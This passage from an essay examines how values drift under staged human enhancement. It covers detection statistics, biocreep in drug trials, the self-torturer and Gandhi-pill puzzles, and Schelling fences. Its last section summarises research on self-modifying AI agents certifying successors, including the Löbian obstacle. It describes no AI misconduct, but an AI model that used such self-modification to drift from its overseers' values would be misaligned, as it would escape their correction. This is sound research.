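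Nobody has measured which kind of drift enhancement would cause, but there are reasons to expect some of it to go in the same direction at each step. If one increase in ability makes people less patient with advice, the next will probably do the same. The checks could also bias the drift towards the reviewing panel's preferences, because the panel is likely to be lenient about changes it approves of.

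A tolerance doesn't prevent slow divergence if examiners measure it only from the previous stage. Suppose they let a difference of up to 0.2 SD pass. After ten steps, the average person could be 2 SD more willing to mislead than the average person at stage 0, and more willing than about 98 per cent of people at that stage, although every group had passed. If examiners measure the same tolerance from stage 0, they permit 0.2 SD in total, however many steps there are. A programme can let the baseline for *ability* move, as Brennan does, and still keep a fixed reference for values.

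### What groups of 50 can reveal

Examiners have to estimate drift from the test scores of a limited number of people, and the averages of two groups differ a little by chance even when nothing has changed.

In the ten-step example, suppose each comparison uses 50 people from the newer stage and 50 from the older one, and nobody takes part in two comparisons. Most stages would need 100 people instead of 50, but the results would be independent, which keeps the sums simple. The chance of detecting a steady drift of 0.1 SD between neighbouring stages follows in four steps:

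1. The typical chance error in the difference between two groups of 50 is √(2/50), or 0.2 SD.
2. By the usual convention, examiners raise an alarm if the difference they observe is more than 1.96 times this error, which is 0.39 SD. With no real change, luck produces such a difference 5 per cent of the time.
3. With a real drift of 0.1 SD, luck has to supply the other 0.29 SD. That is 1.46 times the typical error, and it happens about 7 per cent of the time.
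4. In a little under 1 per cent of cases, luck produces a large difference in the wrong direction, which also raises an alarm. The total is about 8 per cent.

A single check therefore misses the drift 92 times out of 100. The chance that all ten checks miss it is 0.921¹⁰, or 44 per cent, so there is a 56 per cent chance of at least one alarm during the programme. Even with no drift, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent.

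An alarm would thus be weak evidence of drift. If the staff had thought drift and no drift equally likely, an alarm from at least one of the ten checks should raise the probability they give to drift only from 50 to 58 per cent. They would probably repeat the test with 100 new people, which would be sensible, but even if the drift were real, the repeat would miss it 92 per cent of the time. They would then record a false alarm and carry on.

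Comparing stage 10 directly with stage 0 is far more likely to reveal the divergence. The gap between them is 1 SD, five times the typical error, so the result would fall below the alarm line only if chance error shrank the measured gap by more than 0.6 SD. With the same two groups of 50, examiners would detect the gap over 99 per cent of the time.

| Stage examined | True gap from stage 0 | Chance of an alarm when compared with the previous stage | Chance of an alarm when compared with stage 0 |
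|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 SD | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.2 SD | 8% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.4 SD | 8% | 52% |
| 6 | 0.6 SD | 8% | 85% |
| 8 | 0.8 SD | 8% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.0 SD | 8% | Over 99% |

The fixed reference does not help at the first step and becomes reliable only around the sixth. With a five-year wait after each step, that is 30 years into the programme.

Examiners can work out how many people they need for a better chance. Statisticians commonly aim for 80 per cent power, meaning that a test detects a real difference four times out of five. For that, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, times the typical error, because luck pulls a result down by more than 0.84 errors only 20 per cent of the time. With *n* people in each group the error is √(2/*n*), so *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

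*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting a gap of 1 SD takes only 16 people per group, but a gap of 0.5 SD takes 63 and a drift of 0.1 SD takes 1,570. Ten stage-to-stage checks able to detect a 0.1 SD drift would require 31,400 people if each comparison used fresh groups. Most of those people would be enhanced, even though the checks are meant to establish whether enhancing 50 people at a time is safe.

By the same formula, if a programme halves the size of its steps and each new step causes half the drift, examiners need four times as many people to detect the drift from one stage to the next. With twenty steps that each cause 0.05 SD of drift, they would need about 6,300 people per group. The gap between the last stage and stage 0 would still be 1 SD, which 16 people per group are enough to detect.

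### Getting more from the same people

False alarms are also a problem if examiners compare every stage with stage 0. The usual remedy is a stricter alarm line. If each of ten tests has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across the whole programme is about 5 per cent. With that line, examiners would still detect the 1 SD gap between stage 0 and stage 10 about 99 per cent of the time. The ten stage-to-stage tests together would raise an alarm only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if there were no drift.

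Examiners will also want to measure more than one trait. If they test 20 unrelated traits at a checkpoint, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they will get at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time. They need to choose in advance which few traits matter most, or people who favour the next step can dismiss any alarm as one of the expected false ones.

The easiest improvement is to test far more people at stage 0, because unenhanced people are plentiful and testing them harms nobody. With 5,000 people in the stage 0 group and 50 in the enhanced group, the typical error falls from 0.2 to 0.14 SD. This raises the chance of detecting the drift at stage 4 from 52 to 80 per cent. With a five-year wait, examiners would gain close to ten years of warning without enhancing anyone else.

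Following the same people through a step also helps, because people differ from one another much more than they change. If scores taken five years apart have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average change in 50 people is 0.09 SD. The chance of detecting a drift of 0.1 SD then rises from 8 to 20 per cent, so most checks would still miss it.

### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories have a similar problem. A machine that fills bags of flour may start putting one gram too many in each bag. An inspector who weighs a few bags every hour and reacts only to large errors could miss this for weeks. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the errors instead. Random errors mostly cancel in the total, while a small error that is always in the same direction adds up.

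The usual form of the chart subtracts a small allowance from each error and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest error − allowance)

The inspector stops the machine when the total passes a set limit. A second chart does the same for errors in the other direction.

In staged enhancement, the "error" would be the difference between each stage and the one before it. Suppose the ten observed differences are +0.20, −0.05, +0.15, +0.05, −0.10, +0.30, +0.05, +0.20, −0.05 and +0.25 SD. None reaches the alarm line of 0.39 SD, and three are negative, so a panel that looked at them one by one would see only noise. But their running total is 0.55 SD after six steps and 1.00 SD after ten.

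This total is a comparison with stage 0 in another form. If *x*₀ is the average score at stage 0, *x*₁ the average at stage 1, and so on, then:

(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + … + (*x*₁₀ − *x*₉) = *x*₁₀ − *x*₀

Adding up the changes from each stage to the next gives the total change from the first stage to the last, because every stage in between is added once and subtracted once. A programme that has kept its stage-to-stage results can therefore use the first stage as a fixed reference without taking new measurements.

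The chance errors cancel only if the same stage 4 scores are used in the comparisons with stage 3 and stage 5. If every comparison uses fresh groups, the error in the total after ten steps is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63 SD, and examiners would detect the 1 SD divergence only about 35 per cent of the time. The earlier arithmetic assumed fresh groups for simplicity, but a real programme should test one group per stage and use its scores in both comparisons.

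The examiners should also set the allowance at zero. In a factory, it prevents the chart from stopping the machine over trivial errors, and there are thousands more bags to come. In a programme of ten steps, an allowance of 0.05 SD per step would leave a total of 0.5 SD uncounted, bringing back half of the problem the chart was meant to solve. The examiners may as well also drop the rule about never going below zero and plot the plain difference from stage 0.

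Measuring the total change also requires an accurate average for stage 0. If the 50 people tested at the start score 0.15 SD below the true average, every later total will be 0.15 SD too high. Testing later groups can't correct the error, because every total is measured from the same starting figure. This is another reason to test a large group at the start.

### Biocreep in drug trials

The closest real example of slow loss across many approvals comes from medicine. When an effective drug already exists for a deadly infection, doctors can't ethically give trial patients a placebo, so they often run a non-inferiority trial. In these trials, a new drug passes if it is unlikely to be worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. Accepting a slightly weaker drug can be reasonable if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

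Small losses can add up when each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, a problem called biocreep. Drug B may be a little worse than drug A, and drug C a little worse than B, until regulators could eventually approve something no better than a placebo. *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the margins in trials behind 18 newly approved drugs mostly ranged from 5 to 20 percentage points, and that 10 was the most common. If drug A cures 80 patients in 100 and each successor cures ten fewer, the fourth successor cures 40.

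That worst case is unlikely in a well-run trial. The margin has to cover the statistical uncertainty as well as the observed difference, so a drug that is truly ten points worse would pass only about one time in 40. A drug that is three or four points worse is much more likely to pass, and losses of that size could build up.

#### What the simulations found

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials to see how often this would happen. The first trial in each chain compared an effective drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. In each of the next ten trials, a new drug had to be shown to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. They ran each version 1,000 times, and counted a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was no more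 than 1.1 times the rate on the drug.

Biocreep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. Even when most new drugs were much weaker than the first, at most 6 per cent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials cut this to 1 per cent.

The results were worse when conditions changed. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell from 95 to 45 per cent over the chain of trials, perhaps because people who did well on existing drugs stopped volunteering. Up to 16 per cent of chains then produced an ineffective drug, and larger trials reduced this only to about 10 per cent. If new drugs also tended to be weaker than the standard at the time, the share of chains producing an ineffective drug reached 23 per cent.

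In the version that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the first ineffective drug typically did not appear until the ninth trial. In chains where one did appear, the opening trial had also tended to overestimate the first drug by more than usual. Starting with too high an estimate lets weaker drugs through for the rest of the chain, much as a bad stage 0 baseline would distort every later total.

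The simulated trials behind the 6 per cent figure kept a running total back to the starting point, so the figure should not be read as good news about moving references. Each trial added the latest difference to the current standard's estimated advantage over the placebo, which was the sum of the earlier links, and allowed for the growing uncertainty in that sum. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson left out the uncertainty in the standard's estimated effect, the worst settings produced an ineffective drug in more than 40 per cent of chains.

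The simulations also had a safeguard that enhancement lacks. They usually compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect, which might be an old one. Doctors can go back to an earlier drug if a later one turns out to be worse, but stage 6 of enhancement has to build on stage 5, even if people at stage 3 had better judgment.

#### Whether it happens in practice

Evidence from trials is fairly reassuring, but it mostly concerns single comparisons rather than chains of them. In *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. On their scale, 1 means the new and old treatments did equally well, and higher figures favour the old one. The average was 0.994, while the typical margin would have allowed 1.31, so the average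 result was far from the permitted loss.

So a loose tolerance does not cause drift by itself. Most companies are presumably trying to make a drug that works at least as well as its rival, and their successes and failures roughly balance. But Soonawala and colleagues could not rule out that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished. Their result is also compatible with an average as high as 1.01, which would mean 1 per cent more bad outcomes per trial. That increase would be too small to detect in any single trial, but would compound to more than 10 per cent after ten.

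Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, asked instead how well the margins would protect patients if new treatments did tend to be worse. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and assumed, as a moderate scenario, that 69 per cent of the new treatments were truly less effective than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed would still have a 56 per cent chance of being worse. This result depends on the assumed 69 per cent, and Soonawala and colleagues' average gives some reason to think that figure is too high. Even so, the small drop from 69 to 56 per cent means that the margins filter out rather little.

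Gladstone and Vach found a median margin of 0.42 SD in the trials that measured outcomes on a continuous scale. If each stage were allowed to differ from the one before by that much, the total divergence could reach 4.2 SD after ten steps.

Regulators protect patients partly by keeping the comparison drug largely the same across trials. Officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that if a drug wins approval through a non-inferiority trial, later trials will most likely keep using the older comparison drug, unless the newer one has proved superior. The practice isn't perfect, because GAO found that some comparison drugs had themselves been approved on the strength of trials against other active drugs. Karst (2010), in *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies; Finds No Evidence of “Biocreep”*, summarized GAO's findings. But GAO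 also explains that the extent of biocreep can't be determined without a placebo group, which non-inferiority trials usually lack, so finding no evidence of biocreep is much weaker than showing that it didn't occur.

Some fields look more exposed to slow divergence. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that manufacturers of stents and artificial valves may test each generation only against the one before, often with margins that allow over 50 per cent more bad outcomes. The first treatment in the series may also be weak. *Comparative Effectiveness Research* reports that Tsui and colleagues reviewed 162 non-inferiority trials and found that 101 had used a comparison drug that nobody had previously shown to work.

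The nearest parallel to enhancement is probably the search for the shortest effective course of a drug. Researchers might show that eight days of treatment are not much worse than ten, then test six days against eight, and then four against six. Each change shortens the course, so small losses are more likely to add up than they are among rival drugs. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the lengths in one trial, so none becomes the new standard before the others have been compared with the original. A staged programme can't test all its stages at once, but it can use the method that *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends for successive trials, which is to base each margin partly on the original placebo results and not just on the latest head-to-head comparison.

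### What a comparison with stage 0 cannot settle

A fixed reference shows how far a group's values and judgment have shifted, but not whether enhancement caused the shift, which over a long programme could have many other causes.

If the same volunteers take all ten steps at five-year intervals, someone who started at 25 will be 75 at the end. Her views on risk, money and family would probably have changed even without the enhancements. Examiners could avoid this problem by enhancing new 25-year-olds for each stage, but the later groups would have grown up decades after the first, with different schools, news and laws.

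Society also changes, so comparing an enhanced group with old records can be misleading. Suppose support for some form of punishment falls by 0.6 SD across the whole country over 50 years. An enhanced group that changed exactly as much as everyone else would appear to have diverged by 0.6 SD. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the country became 0.6 SD more honest while the enhanced group stayed the same, the comparison would show no divergence, even though something had kept the group from changing along with everyone else.

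Drug researchers also face this problem. According to *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, a drug's advantage over a placebo may be smaller today than when it was last measured, which the abstract calls placebo creep. A non-inferiority margin based on the old figure would then be too generous. In a thesis on how treatment effects change with the year of publication, Duro found changes in both directions that were small on average, so an old reference can still be useful. But Duro concludes that researchers need to check whether a reference has stayed constant rather than assume it has.

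The test may not stay usable across all the stages, because of ceilings, questions that change meaning, and response shift. If no single test works at both stage 0 and stage 10, examiners have to link two tests. They could use the original test through stage 4, give a harder one alongside it at stages 3 and 4 to see how the scores correspond, and use only the harder test after that. The measured total change would then again depend partly on a series of comparisons, whose errors can add up. If every step needed a new link, and each link was off by 0.05 SD in the same direction, the total would be off by 0.5 SD after ten steps.

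Even a perfect measure of divergence would include changes we want. People at stage 10 may be less cruel than people at stage 0, or may have given up a common prejudice because they saw that the arguments for it were bad. Millidge's point about history applies here, since a programme that began several centuries ago with a strict limit on divergence would have kept everyone close to values that most people now find appalling. But if examiners excuse changes that seem like improvements, they are again judging by their own values.

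Examiners should probably treat a large divergence as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem, and ask the questions that distinguish learning from a change in values. They should tolerate less change in some traits than in others. Learning can easily change someone's opinion about prisons, but it is hard to think of a discovery that should make her more willing to lie to the people who check her work.

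### The unenhanced comparison group

Examiners need a comparison group of people who live through the same years without being enhanced, so that they can separate the effects of enhancement from those of ageing and historical events. The programme could recruit twice as many suitable volunteers as it needs and choose by lot who receives each enhancement. Without a lottery, the two groups would differ from the start, because people who want to be enhanced are unlikely to be typical.

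Examiners then subtract the comparison group's change from the enhanced group's. If the enhanced group has become 1.0 SD more cautious since stage 0 and the comparison group 0.7 SD, only 0.3 SD is left to attribute to the enhancement. If the enhanced group hasn't changed and the comparison group has moved by 0.6 SD, the subtraction shows a gap that examiners would miss if they used only the old records.

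Two comparison groups would be better than one. The first is the volunteers who lost the original lottery. They age along with the enhanced group, so they show how people of that generation change over time. The second is a new sample of young adults every five years, which shows how society has changed. If a later stage consists of newly enhanced 25-year-olds, the second group is the right comparison.

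Subtracting the comparison group's average makes drift harder to detect, because that average has its own chance error. Following the same 50 people through one step gave a 20 per cent chance of detecting a drift of 0.1 SD. With a comparison group of 50, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. A much larger comparison group would recover most of the loss, and unenhanced people are easier to find than enhanced people.

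The European Medicines Agency gives similar advice. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, reports that the agency suggests including a placebo group wherever possible, so that researchers can compare both the old and the new drug with no treatment. Often researchers can't include one, because patients would die without a drug that is known to work. Leaving a healthy volunteer unenhanced deprives her of nothing she needs, at least in the early stages. If enhanced people later earn far more and get the most interesting jobs, members of the comparison group will have a growing reason to leave it, and those who stay for 50 years may be unusually content or stubborn.

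Enhanced people will also write books, run companies and talk to their unenhanced friends, so some of their attitudes will spread to the unenhanced group. This makes the two groups look more alike, which makes a test for similarity easier to pass. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients don't keep to the treatment they were assigned. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if just 10 per cent of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent.

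If enhanced people changed the whole society's values, their group and the comparison group would shift together, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would not reveal the shift. The stage 0 records would still reveal it, although they could not prove its cause, so examiners need those records as well as the living comparison group. Another comparison group, in a country with no enhanced people, might help to find the cause for as long as such a country existed.

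### Rare individuals

All these methods measure averages, and an average can hardly change even when a few people change drastically. If one person in a group of 50 becomes 3 SD more ruthless and nobody else changes, the group's average rises by 0.06 SD. If three people do, it rises by 0.18 SD, and a comparison with 50 unenhanced people would detect that rise only about 15 per cent of the time.

Examiners can count cases instead, but finding none in 50 people is still consistent with a rate of about 6 per cent. At a rate of 5.8 per cent, a group of 50 would have no cases about 5 per cent of the time, since (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. When no cases are found, dividing 3 by the number of people examined gives roughly this upper limit on the rate. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, examiners need to find no cases in about 300 people, and to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000.

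Pooling results across stages assumes that the risk is the same at every stage, which is the assumption that failed in Rennes. If there were no cases in ten groups of 50 people, pooling all 500 would put the rate below 0.6 per cent. But if the danger appears only at high levels of ability, only the 50 people at stage 10 provide evidence about it, and the upper limit on the rate is still 6 per cent.

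Some unenhanced people are ruthless too, so examiners would often be looking for an increase over an existing rate. Suppose 1 per cent of unenhanced people meet the examiners' definition of ruthlessness, and enhancement doubles this to 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, the examiners would need about 2,300 people in each group. A group of 50 would be far too small, and the programme would have to enhance thousands of people at one stage before it could find out.

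It is more practical to compare each person with her own record from stage 0. If scores normally have a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, a person's score has to move by about 1.2 SD to stand out from ordinary variation, and two or three people in any group of 50 will move that far by chance. Examiners can interview the people whose scores move this much at length and look at how they have treated others. They can also keep a running total of each person's changes. Someone whose ruthlessness rises by 0.3 SD at every step would not stand out at any single checkpoint, but her total would reach 1.5 SD after five. The total includes only changes the tests detect, so someone who has learned to give the same answers as before would still look unchanged.

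## Whether approval at every step amounts to approval of the whole

The people at stage 0 might reject stage 10 even if the people at each stage had studied the next one carefully and freely approved it. This could happen even if the examiners' tests measured the drift at every step exactly and nobody hid anything.

Approval of each step carries over to the whole series only if acceptance is transitive, meaning that whenever stage 0 accepts stage 1 and stage 1 accepts stage 2, stage 0 must also accept stage 2. Acceptance is not transitive if each stage accepts any successor that differs from it by no more than a set tolerance, because small differences can add up to one that stage 0 would reject. Similarly, ten villages along a straight road can each be an hour's walk from the next, but the last is then nine hours from the first.

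### Quinn's self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man whose preferences never change and who nevertheless approves every step towards a result he would hate. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the man wears a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little between neighbouring settings that he can't feel the difference. He agrees to these terms:

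1. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was.
2. He then either leaves the dial alone or moves it up by one setting.
3. Each time he moves it up, he receives $10,000.
4. He can never turn it down again.

The choice looks easy each week because the next setting feels the same as the present one and he would be $10,000 richer. The same reasoning works at settings 3, 300 and 999, so after about 19 years he reaches the top of the dial with $10 million. By then he is in so much pain that, as White (2017) says, he would give back all the money to have the device turned off. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences run in a circle.

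He can't blame ignorance, because the weekly trials let him feel the highest setting before he accepts the first payment. He is better informed than anyone at stage 0, who can't temporarily try stage 10. Quinn thought most of us resemble this man in some way, since we like to eat and also care how we look.

In a staged programme, the five IQ points gained at each step correspond to the payment, and the drift in values corresponds to the current. A panel might decide at each of ten steps that five more points are well worth a 0.1 SD increase in willingness to mislead people, yet think that 50 points are not worth an increase of a whole SD.

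### Is one of the steps a mistake?

Arntzenius and McCarthy argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain and criticise this argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012).

On this reply, neighbouring settings are not really the same to the man. Suppose he tries each setting many times, in different orders, and describes it each time in terms such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He describes the lowest and highest settings differently, so how often he uses each description must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and moderately painful 3.7 per cent, and the next one 96 and 4 per cent. This is evidence that the second setting hurts a little more on average, though he can't feel the difference on any one occasion. He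 should therefore count a small increase in average pain against each move, and at some point that increase will outweigh another $10,000.

Simple arithmetic supports this. If he would pay $15 million to avoid the pain at setting 1,000, that averages $15,000 for each of the thousand moves. He earns only $10,000 per move, so at least one of them must be a bad bargain.

For a staged programme, this means that a panel shouldn't treat a drift as zero because it is too small to detect. It should charge each step for the drift it probably brings. Suppose, for illustration, that each step is worth 7 units of benefit, and that the harm grows with the square of the number of steps:

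| Steps taken | Total benefit | Total harm | Net gain since stage 0 | Net gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | 25 | 10 | −2 |
| 7 | 49 | 49 | 0 | −6 |
| 10 | 70 | 100 | −30 | −12 |

The best place to stop is after the third or fourth step. A panel that asked only whether people were still better off than at stage 0 would continue until the seventh step, when the whole gain had been lost. Comparing people with a fixed reference is therefore a poor stopping rule by itself, and examiners also have to ask what the latest step added.

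Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that a bad step always exists. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every decision to smoke one is identical to the last, so there is no particular cigarette at which the risk starts to outweigh the pleasure. The standard theory of rational choice implies that a person with settled preferences must smoke always or never, although smoking a few and then giving up seems sensible. Enhancement could be similar. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the group that takes it, ten steps have a 9.6 per cent chance of ruining at least one group. Someone might reasonably accept 1 per cent for a gain of five points and reject 9.6 per cent for 50, without being able to name the step that should be refused.

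They also imagine a man called Barry, who already has back pain as bad as the self-torturer's at one of the settings where the self-torturer ought to stop. Scientists offer Barry $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his pain imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. He would be foolish to refuse. So whether a step is reasonable depends partly on whether more steps will follow, which the standard theory doesn't allow.

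### Stopping when nothing is wrong with the next step

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No single hour of work is essential to the book, and reading one more newspaper article never prevents an author from finishing it. But an author who always reads one more article will never finish. The author's whole pattern of behaviour is at fault, though the author may not have acted irrationally at any one moment.

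The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living fairly free of pain. He may stop at any setting that gives him an acceptable amount of both, even though the next setting always looks slightly better. He makes a mistake if he doesn't stop in time.

If this is right, an inquiry held after stage 10 might find that the panel had made no mistake at any checkpoint. If the rules let the panel refuse a step only when it finds something wrong with that step, the programme would have no way to stop. Somebody needs the authority to decide that the programme has gone far enough, even when the next step looks good.

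The panel also needs to know how many steps came before. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who thinks his pain comes from an accident and doesn't expect another offer. Each of his choices is sensible given what he knows, but he still ends in agony. A panel that sees only the records of the previous stage is in a similar position.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. It can't succeed, he says, if these cases are only versions of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. The dispute matters for theories of rationality, but a programme can prepare for either answer by having both better measurement and the authority to stop, which don't interfere with each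 other. Better measurement might find a hidden bad step if there is one, but if there isn't, only a decision about the whole series will help.

### Gandhi's pills

The self-torturer dislikes pain as much at the end as at the beginning, so he would at least warn other people. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a worse case in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012).

Suppose somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. The person then offers him the same sum to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. With 99 per cent of his reluctance left he would still be a pacifist, and the money might save lives, so he accepts. After careful thought he might decide to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent, the lowest level at which he can be sure he would still pursue his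 pacifist ideals.

But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has 95 per cent of the original Gandhi's reluctance to kill. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing another five points, he will go from 95 to 90, then to 85, and after 100 pills he will have $100 million and no reluctance.

Each Gandhi approved of the next, and only the original would object to the last. The last Gandhi will have no regrets, like the contented victims in Agar's film example.

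Only some kinds of drift would make people more likely to approve the next enhancement. A loss of caution or of concern for honesty might do so, but a change in musical taste wouldn't. Alexander's general rule is that a slippery slope is real wherever a change affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later changes.

Examiners could test whether the standard of approval changes between stages. They could describe several imaginary steps, including each one's benefits and effects on values, and ask people at every stage which ones they would allow. If people at stage 4 would allow steps that people at stage 0 refused on the same evidence, the standard has changed.

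### A limit fixed in advance

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to set a limit while he still has his original values. He could swear to take only five pills, or he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend who must destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence because it relies on a Schelling point, a game theory term that here means an arbitrary point that gains special importance as a dividing line.

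The oath is the weaker version because a changed Gandhi has to keep it. The friend has taken no pills, but the threat works only while Gandhi cares about his possessions. In a staged programme, it would be safer if the limit were enforced by people who haven't taken the steps and who control the means of taking another.

The obvious objection is that any such limit is arbitrary. If five pills are acceptable, why not six? Tenenbaum and Raffman raise this objection against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks the self-torturer should choose a stopping point beforehand and keep to it. Suppose the man plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. He has more money than he planned, and he can't tell the pain from the level he had planned to accept. It is hard to see what he did wrong. Bratman answers that if the man abandons his plan at 25, he has little reason to think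 he will keep to any later one, so he should expect to continue to the end of the dial and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational man knows the end of the dial is unacceptable and can stop at some other point before it.

Bratman's critics are more convincing about the self-torturer, who minds pain as much at setting 26 as he did at 25. Gandhi, however, is less inclined to stop after the sixth pill than he was when he made his plan. Bratman's fear that the self-torturer will keep going is a guess about his psychology, but the pills do make Gandhi more willing to continue. Staged enhancement could resemble either case, and the more a step affects caution and honesty, the closer it comes to Gandhi's.

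A limit can also be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary. A voting age of 18 is no better than one of 18 years and a month, but a country needs to choose one. Alexander describes planning to stop playing a computer game at midnight. When midnight comes, ten more minutes always seem worth it. He can stop if he compares stopping at midnight with playing all night, because no later time stands out as midnight does and he probably won't keep to a later limit.

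The drawback of a limit is that a programme might stop too soon. In the illustration above, stopping after two steps would give up 2 of the 12 units available. Going on to the tenth step would turn a gain of 12 into a loss of 30. If those figures are even roughly right, it is better to set the limit too low than too high.

A limit on the number of steps is also easier to enforce than a limit on divergence. Divergence can only be estimated, with a margin of error, and able people who want another step will find reasons to dispute the estimate. But a count of steps doesn't measure how people's values have changed, so it would stop a good programme as surely as a bad one. A reasonable compromise is to fix the number at the start and let unenhanced people raise it once they have seen the evidence on divergence. They could then correct the limit if Stage 0 was too timid, and people with changed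 values could not move it by themselves.

### No step marks the start of radical enhancement

A less arbitrary limit would be the point where moderate enhancement becomes radical. Brennan considers the objection that no such point exists, because one more moderate enhancement never seems to make the total radical, just as one more grain never seems to make a heap. A critic could conclude that "radical" is meaningless and that arguments for radical enhancement should therefore be dismissed.

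Brennan's first answer is that people recognise a heap without knowing which grain made it one. There are clear cases of radical enhancement too, such as telepathy or running at 100 miles an hour. Brennan then lists four signs that an enhancement is probably radical:

- It gives people an ability that no unenhanced human could have.
- It changes their moral status, or is very likely to.
- It significantly changes how vulnerable they are, in body or mind.
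- It leaves enhanced and unenhanced people unable to relate to one another.

None of the four signs is proof. Someone who could jump ten feet straight up would easily beat the human record, which Brennan gives as 5.4 feet, but that doesn't seem radical. Brennan thinks only the first sign must be present in every case.

This is a good answer to the charge that the word is empty. Brennan needs no more than that, because weak transhumanism allows humanity to reach a radical level eventually. The list is less useful to a panel that wants to stop before then, because each sign raises the paradox of the heap again. The list doesn't settle how large a change in vulnerability is significant, or how badly people must fail to understand each other before they are unable to relate.

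The list would also give no warning in the ten-step example. People with an IQ of 150 already exist, so the average person at stage 10 would lack the one sign that Brennan considers necessary, even if the group's values had diverged by a full SD. A programme can go badly wrong without becoming radical, so the limit should depend on values and judgment as well as on ability.

### Why a reasoner can't certify its own copy

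In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a formal version of the question in which nothing drifts at all. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents approve others like themselves, and so on, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The difficulty appears as soon as anyone tries to build such an agent in the simplest way:

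1. The first agent acts only if it can prove, in some fixed system of logic, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The successor will meet situations that the first agent can't foresee, so the first agent can't check its actions one by one.
3. The first agent therefore needs a general proof that everything its successor does will be safe. Since the successor acts only on proofs, this requires the principle that whatever the system proves is true.
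4. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. If a system of this kind can prove "if this system proves *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. A system that could prove the principle for every *P* could prove anything, including that 0 equals 1.

The first agent must therefore reject a successor exactly as reliable as itself. This is the reverse of Gandhi's problem, where every version approved a successor it should have refused.

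The simplest repair is to give the first agent a stronger system than its successor. If T0 is the basic system, T1 is T0 plus the assumption that T0's proofs are reliable, T2 is T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T10 can certify a successor that uses T9, which can certify one that uses T8. Each successor can prove less than the one before, and the tenth, which has only T0, can't certify a successor. Starting with T100 makes the chain longer but still finite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more technical ways around the obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem.

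Later work has made the obstacle look less fundamental. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be very confident in its successor without proving that the successor is never wrong. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties down a chain of successors. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that sort for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They study several versions of updateless decision theory. Under this theory, which is similar in principle to Gandhi's oath, an agent keeps to the plan that looked best from its starting point, even after it has learned more.

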